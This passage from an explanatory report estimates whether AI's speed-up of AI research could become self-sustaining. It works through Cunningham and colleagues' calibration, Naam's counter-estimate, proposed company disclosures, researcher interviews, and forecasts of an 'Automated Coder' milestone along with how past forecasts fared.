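A doubled pace does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic's supply of chips and staff was growing too. To estimate how close AI research is to that point, Cunningham and colleagues split their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three factors. They treat people, AI researchers and experimental compute as parts of a single quantity, research effort. Progress keeps accelerating if

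return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

The return to research plays the same role as *r*, the returns to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, and they assume that research effort also triples because staff numbers and chips have each grown about threefold a year. This gives a return of about 1.

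Models trained with 1% more compute score 0.065 points higher on the ECI on average, and models trained with three times as much score about 7 points higher. This is equivalent to about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so they also use 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

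There is almost no direct evidence on how strongly research effort responds to capability, so they calculate how strong the response would have to be. Each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

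They then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of what has happened. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If uplift grew from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15% per point, uplift would have exceeded 9.

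Multiplying the three factors gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, where 0.087 is ln(4)/16. A 1% improvement in algorithms therefore leads to roughly a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on. These later gains shrink toward zero and add up to about 1.3%. AI still speeds up research in this case, but the feedback is too weak to keep progress accelerating.

### How much the calibration can bear

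The 9% figure is probably too high as an average, because people tend to overstate how much AI speeds up their own work, and because a gain in staff productivity raises total research output by a smaller percentage.

However, an average can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose uplift had reached only 1.1 after the first 8 of the 16 points, then risen to 4 over the last 8. Each of the last 8 points would have increased uplift by more than 17%, which is above the threshold.

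The return to research is also uncertain. In the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. This change alone would make the estimate of 9% high enough for self-sustaining acceleration, reversing the conclusion.

Faster growth in research effort would have the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the recent surge in inference compute because they think inference compute is still a small part of research spending. If it made up 10% of spending and grew 100-fold in a year while everything else tripled, research effort would grow about 4.3-fold, the return would fall to about 0.76, and the threshold would rise to about 20%.

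The cost of inference may no longer be minor compared with salaries, at least at OpenAI. The median researcher there uses $2,400 worth of inference a day at customer prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days.

Cunningham and colleagues consider 6.5 the best measured of the three figures, but it depends on better algorithms being interchangeable with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from some algorithms depend on scale, so if companies stopped adding chips, new algorithms might improve capability by less than assumed in the calibration.

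The calibration also omits some feedback loops. AI can make inference cheaper, which lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. This could push the total above 1 even if the main loop alone stays below it. METR's results on NanoGPT suggest that this loop is weak for now, because the agents soon stopped finding improvements. More capable AI also brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data. This growth could produce acceleration even if the condition for fixed inputs is not met, but Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

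In a METR research note, Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They give data, chips and the limited range of AI's abilities as reasons an acceleration might not last, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why Naam's estimate is so much lower

The futurist Ramez Naam calculated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, where a loop sustains itself at 1, that would put its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2. Their figures give 0.56, so the loop would have to be only 1.8 times stronger.

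Naam emphasises how often AI still needs help with real research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of roughly 15 minutes. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed at 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but he thinks the gap is too large for this to be the only explanation.

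His comparison is good evidence that AI is far from doing research alone, but weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research now. An agent that needs occasional help can still save a researcher a lot of time, so Anthropic's pace could double even if AI completed none of its research autonomously.

To lower 0.56 to Naam's range by changing only the return to research, that return would have to be between about 0.18 and 0.36 instead of 1. Naam does expect diminishing returns, but these values are lower than even the corrected ones of 0.4 to 0.6 that follow from Ho and Whitfill's work. If only the response of capability to efficiency changed, it would have to be between about 1.2 and 2.3 instead of 6.5, which would be a big error in the best-measured factor.

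That leaves the response of research effort as the most likely source of most of the difference. It would have to be 1.5% to 3% per ECI point instead of 9%. Over 16 points, that gives an uplift of only 1.3 to 1.6, close to the lower end of METR's survey.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second method, which can produce the same result without a survey. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on inference shows how much extra AI labour would add to research. One more ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more inference compute. If 10% of research spending went to inference, each point would raise research effort by 1.5% to 3%, the same as Naam's range. Reaching the 15% threshold would require at least half of all research spending to go to inference.

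The table shows how strongly the result depends on these choices. Each row changes one thing in the original calibration.

| Inputs | Strength of the loop | How many times stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Original calibration, with an uplift of 4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Uplift of 2 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Uplift of 1.4 | 0.14 | 7.3 |
| Uplift of 4, but labour has a third of the weight in research | 0.19 | 5.3 |
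| Inference takes 10% of research spending | 0.10 to 0.20 | 5 to 10 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 | Already strong enough |

The spending method assumes that companies already buy the right amount of inference, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute going to coding agents suggests that they are still adjusting how much they buy. If companies have been buying too little, their spending understates what AI labour is worth. The survey method probably overstates it, so the true figure may lie between the two estimates.

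### What companies could publish

Better data could narrow this range and show which input limits research. The table lists data that Cunningham and colleagues request and measures that Chan and colleagues propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

| Data | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Research spending on staff, experiments, inference and data, each year | Which inputs companies find most valuable, and how much AI labour adds |
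| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | How fast research effort is really growing |
| Training compute for models released since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is improving |
| Efficiency gains measured at several sizes of model | Whether better algorithms help without more training compute |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Whether AI replaces some kinds of staff and leaves others scarce |
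| How researchers divide their time | Whether work is piling up at human review or decision-making |
| Randomised trials comparing newer models with older ones | How much each gain in capability raises productivity |
| AI's results on real training problems, and its share of technical advances | Whether agents can make important discoveries without people |

The spending data would be the most useful first step, because they are used to estimate both the return to research and what AI labour adds. But they would not be enough to identify the bottleneck. A company might spend more on experiments because chips are scarce, or because AI has made good ideas plentiful. Trials that give teams different amounts of labour and compute would distinguish between these explanations, but they cost much more than publishing the spending data.

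METR's November report included an analysis of possible bottlenecks, but according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted it. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted, saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive data confidentially to auditors or governments, and that governments might then publish industry-wide totals.

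## What researchers and forecasters say when asked

Researchers at AI companies see some of their employers' unpublished data, so it is worth asking what they expect. Outside forecasters lack that access, but many give probabilities and dates that readers can later compare with what happened.

### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed for a study published in March 2026, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had left such companies. The others were nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits. Ten of the 25 came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and used open questions, so participants did not choose from a list of bottlenecks.

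Field then read the transcripts and labelled their themes. Nobody else labelled them independently, so there is no measure of how far a second reader would have agreed. For the study's charts, Claude read each transcript and sorted the participants into categories.

In 16 transcripts, interviewees named something that could limit or change the path to automated AI research. Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in five. More people, 15, distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, but some of them were optimists, so ideas are not necessarily the most feared bottleneck. Of the 11 who mentioned compute, some saw an engineering problem that further scaling would solve, while others saw a physical barrier to explosive growth.

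The 25 researchers interviewed were not a random sample, and six out of seven people invited did not take part. Even if the sample had been random, the results would be compatible with 24% to 65% of researchers mentioning compute and 7% to 41% mentioning data. The interviews are good evidence that well-informed researchers take each of these limits seriously, but they cannot show which concern is most common.

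The reasoning behind the answers is more useful than the answers themselves. One researcher at a frontier company said that human time is a key constraint now, but would stop being one once models could judge their own answers well enough. In ten interviews, people pointed out that chips serving customers can't be used for research, and thought this might lead a company to keep its best research models for itself.

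### Six years of progress in two

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study of whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median probability was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for a future in which AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects.

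In the original study, METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), the 18% is the superforecasters' figure. The experts' median hardly changed, from 20% to 20.5%. METR ran the study with the Forecasting Research Institute, with only eight experts and ten superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions. Most of them qualified through a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

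Both groups considered whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did between the start of 2018 and the start of 2024. That would require progress three times as fast as in those six years. Both groups thought the growth of physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, so most of the acceleration would have to come from software.

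How much faster software would have to improve to triple the pace of AI progress depends on software's share of past progress. If that share was half, as Forethought assumes, software would have to improve five times as fast while hardware kept growing at its old rate (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3). If it was two-thirds, as Redwood Research estimates, four times as fast would be enough. With an equal split and hardware growing at half its old rate, software would have to improve 5.5 times as fast. All three figures are below the ceiling of 5.7 implied by the manufacturing elasticity, so that elasticity does not rule out a threefold acceleration. But with equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, a fivefold pace of software progress would require more than 1,000 times today's research labour, even if ideas did not get harder to find.

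The forecasts also depended on what AI could do. METR found that AI beating people at day-long research tasks would barely change either group's forecasts, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The forecasting experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Davidson and Houlden's 60% assumes a similar condition, full automation, so much of the gap between 20% and 60% may come from doubt that AI will replace researchers in time.

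METR calls the results suggestive. Some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. With eight experts, one or two changed answers could move the median noticeably.

### The same model with different inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 gigawatts in 2024. This is growth of about 17% a year. Computing power would grow faster, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

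The panel also expected little recovery in junior hiring. People with up to a year's experience make up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023, and the median expert thought the share would stay close to 7% until 2040. Some respondents gave AI as a reason, which fits the view that AI replaces routine work before experienced judgement. Others pointed to the wider economy.

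The institute asked about data centres, hiring and AI capabilities in separate questions, so the answers do not show how a change in one forecast would affect another. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* shows this for older forecasts. It uses predictions that experts and superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament about existential risks as inputs to an Epoch AI model of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

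| Input or result | Epoch AI | Tournament experts | Tournament superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Growth in spending on the largest training run per year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 20% | 6% to 11% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |

Changing these assumptions moves the median by 16 to 29 years. The model gave a 65% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the inputs of the tournament's experts, and 53% with those of its superforecasters. But when asked directly, the experts said 16% and the superforecasters 3.75%. Their expectation of slow growth in spending and algorithms therefore explains only part of their scepticism. They must also have doubted that meeting the model's conditions would be enough to produce transformative AI.

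### When AI could replace a company's programmers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, publishes forecast dates for a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

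The main reason was faster progress in coding. Both had thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder, from succeeding at 80% of tasks that take a person three years to succeeding at 80% of tasks that take one year. At a constant doubling time of 4 months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

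In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a method based on uplift in coding. In its simplest form, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at regular intervals. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* is the uplift of an Automated Coder and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Counting from August 2026, the table shows how the date moves when one of these estimates changes.

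| Assumption | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three estimates | 21 months | Mid-2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 months | Late 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | 33 months | Mid-2029 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | Late 2028 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months | 15 months | Late 2027 |
| Uplift doubles every 10 months | 42 months | Early 2030 |

The evidence for the doubling time is weak. It comes partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Part of that rise may come from a change in method, because the first figure is the median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a different kind of average from a later survey.

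The group's full model gives similar dates whether it uses uplift, time horizons or company revenue, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

The project changed its model to include the training a company has to do before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The model does not represent data separately and in effect treats data as improving in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would make the forecast date for the Automated Coder a bit later. As for talent, he now thinks AI's research taste will improve faster than he had expected, because of an evaluation by P-Zero Research.

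Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, makes the largest allowance for obstacles that the model leaves out. His simulations give a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowers to 60%. In a quarter of the simulations, he also requires at least six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, in case some research steps have to happen in sequence.

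All of the group's dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. If they hold back for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with Astra, the milestones would come later even if the model were right about everything else.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The pilot study's question remains open until the end of 2028, but some narrower questions already have answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the actual scores. The forecasters were almost exactly right on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, predicting 40% when the best score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low on OSWorld, a test of computer use, where they predicted 60% and the actual score was 72.6%, and on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 percentage points below the actual score.

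The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a larger error. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the leading models when the experts were asked had solved three between them. The forecast was still much too low, but with so few problems, the rise in the score exaggerates how far AI had advanced.

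The tournament's 2022 forecasts of inputs were also too low. The experts' figures imply that the largest training run in 2026 would cost at most about $86 million, and the superforecasters' imply about $43 million. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million. The tournament's growth rates are averages up to 2050, so the forecasters may have expected faster growth in the early years, but hardly enough to account for the gap. Algorithmic efficiency has also grown at least threefold a year, according to the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list, which is well above either group's range.

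People who follow AI closely have made the same kind of error. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a newsletter post, predicted in January the length of the software tasks that AI could complete by the end of the year. By early March, the prediction already looked too conservative.

The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. Uplift in AI research fell much further behind the scenario than most other measures did, partly because the group now thinks uplift was lower at the scenario's starting point than it had assumed. Zuckerberg's forecast about AI-written code, by contrast, was about right for Anthropic.

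So forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests, while the best-known fast scenario overestimated how much AI would speed up research. One would expect this if bottlenecks offset much of the gain from better coding. But the pattern rests on one scenario, and the figures for the speed-up are estimates.

### Employers and professional background

Most of the frontier-company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed saw a clear path to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. Employers' interests could explain the difference. Some sceptical participants noted that AI companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Academics face pressures too. One PhD student said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot."

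Another explanation is that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. Researchers there have also watched earlier objections to AI progress turn out to be wrong. Former employees could help distinguish these explanations, because they have the inside experience without the current salary. The four in the study had mixed views, but that is too few people to draw a conclusion from.

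The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to predictions by researchers at AI companies. It reasons that if nobody at those companies thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it will happen by then.

Professional background seems to affect what people expect AI can do. In the pilot study, the gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5 when both assumed that AI could beat researchers at month-long projects. In its larger panel, the Forecasting Research Institute finds that the two groups answer most questions similarly, and that experts usually expect more progress when they differ. Both groups underestimated progress on three benchmarks in an earlier study by the institute. The institute now hopes to identify its most accurate panelists and see what they believe about other questions.
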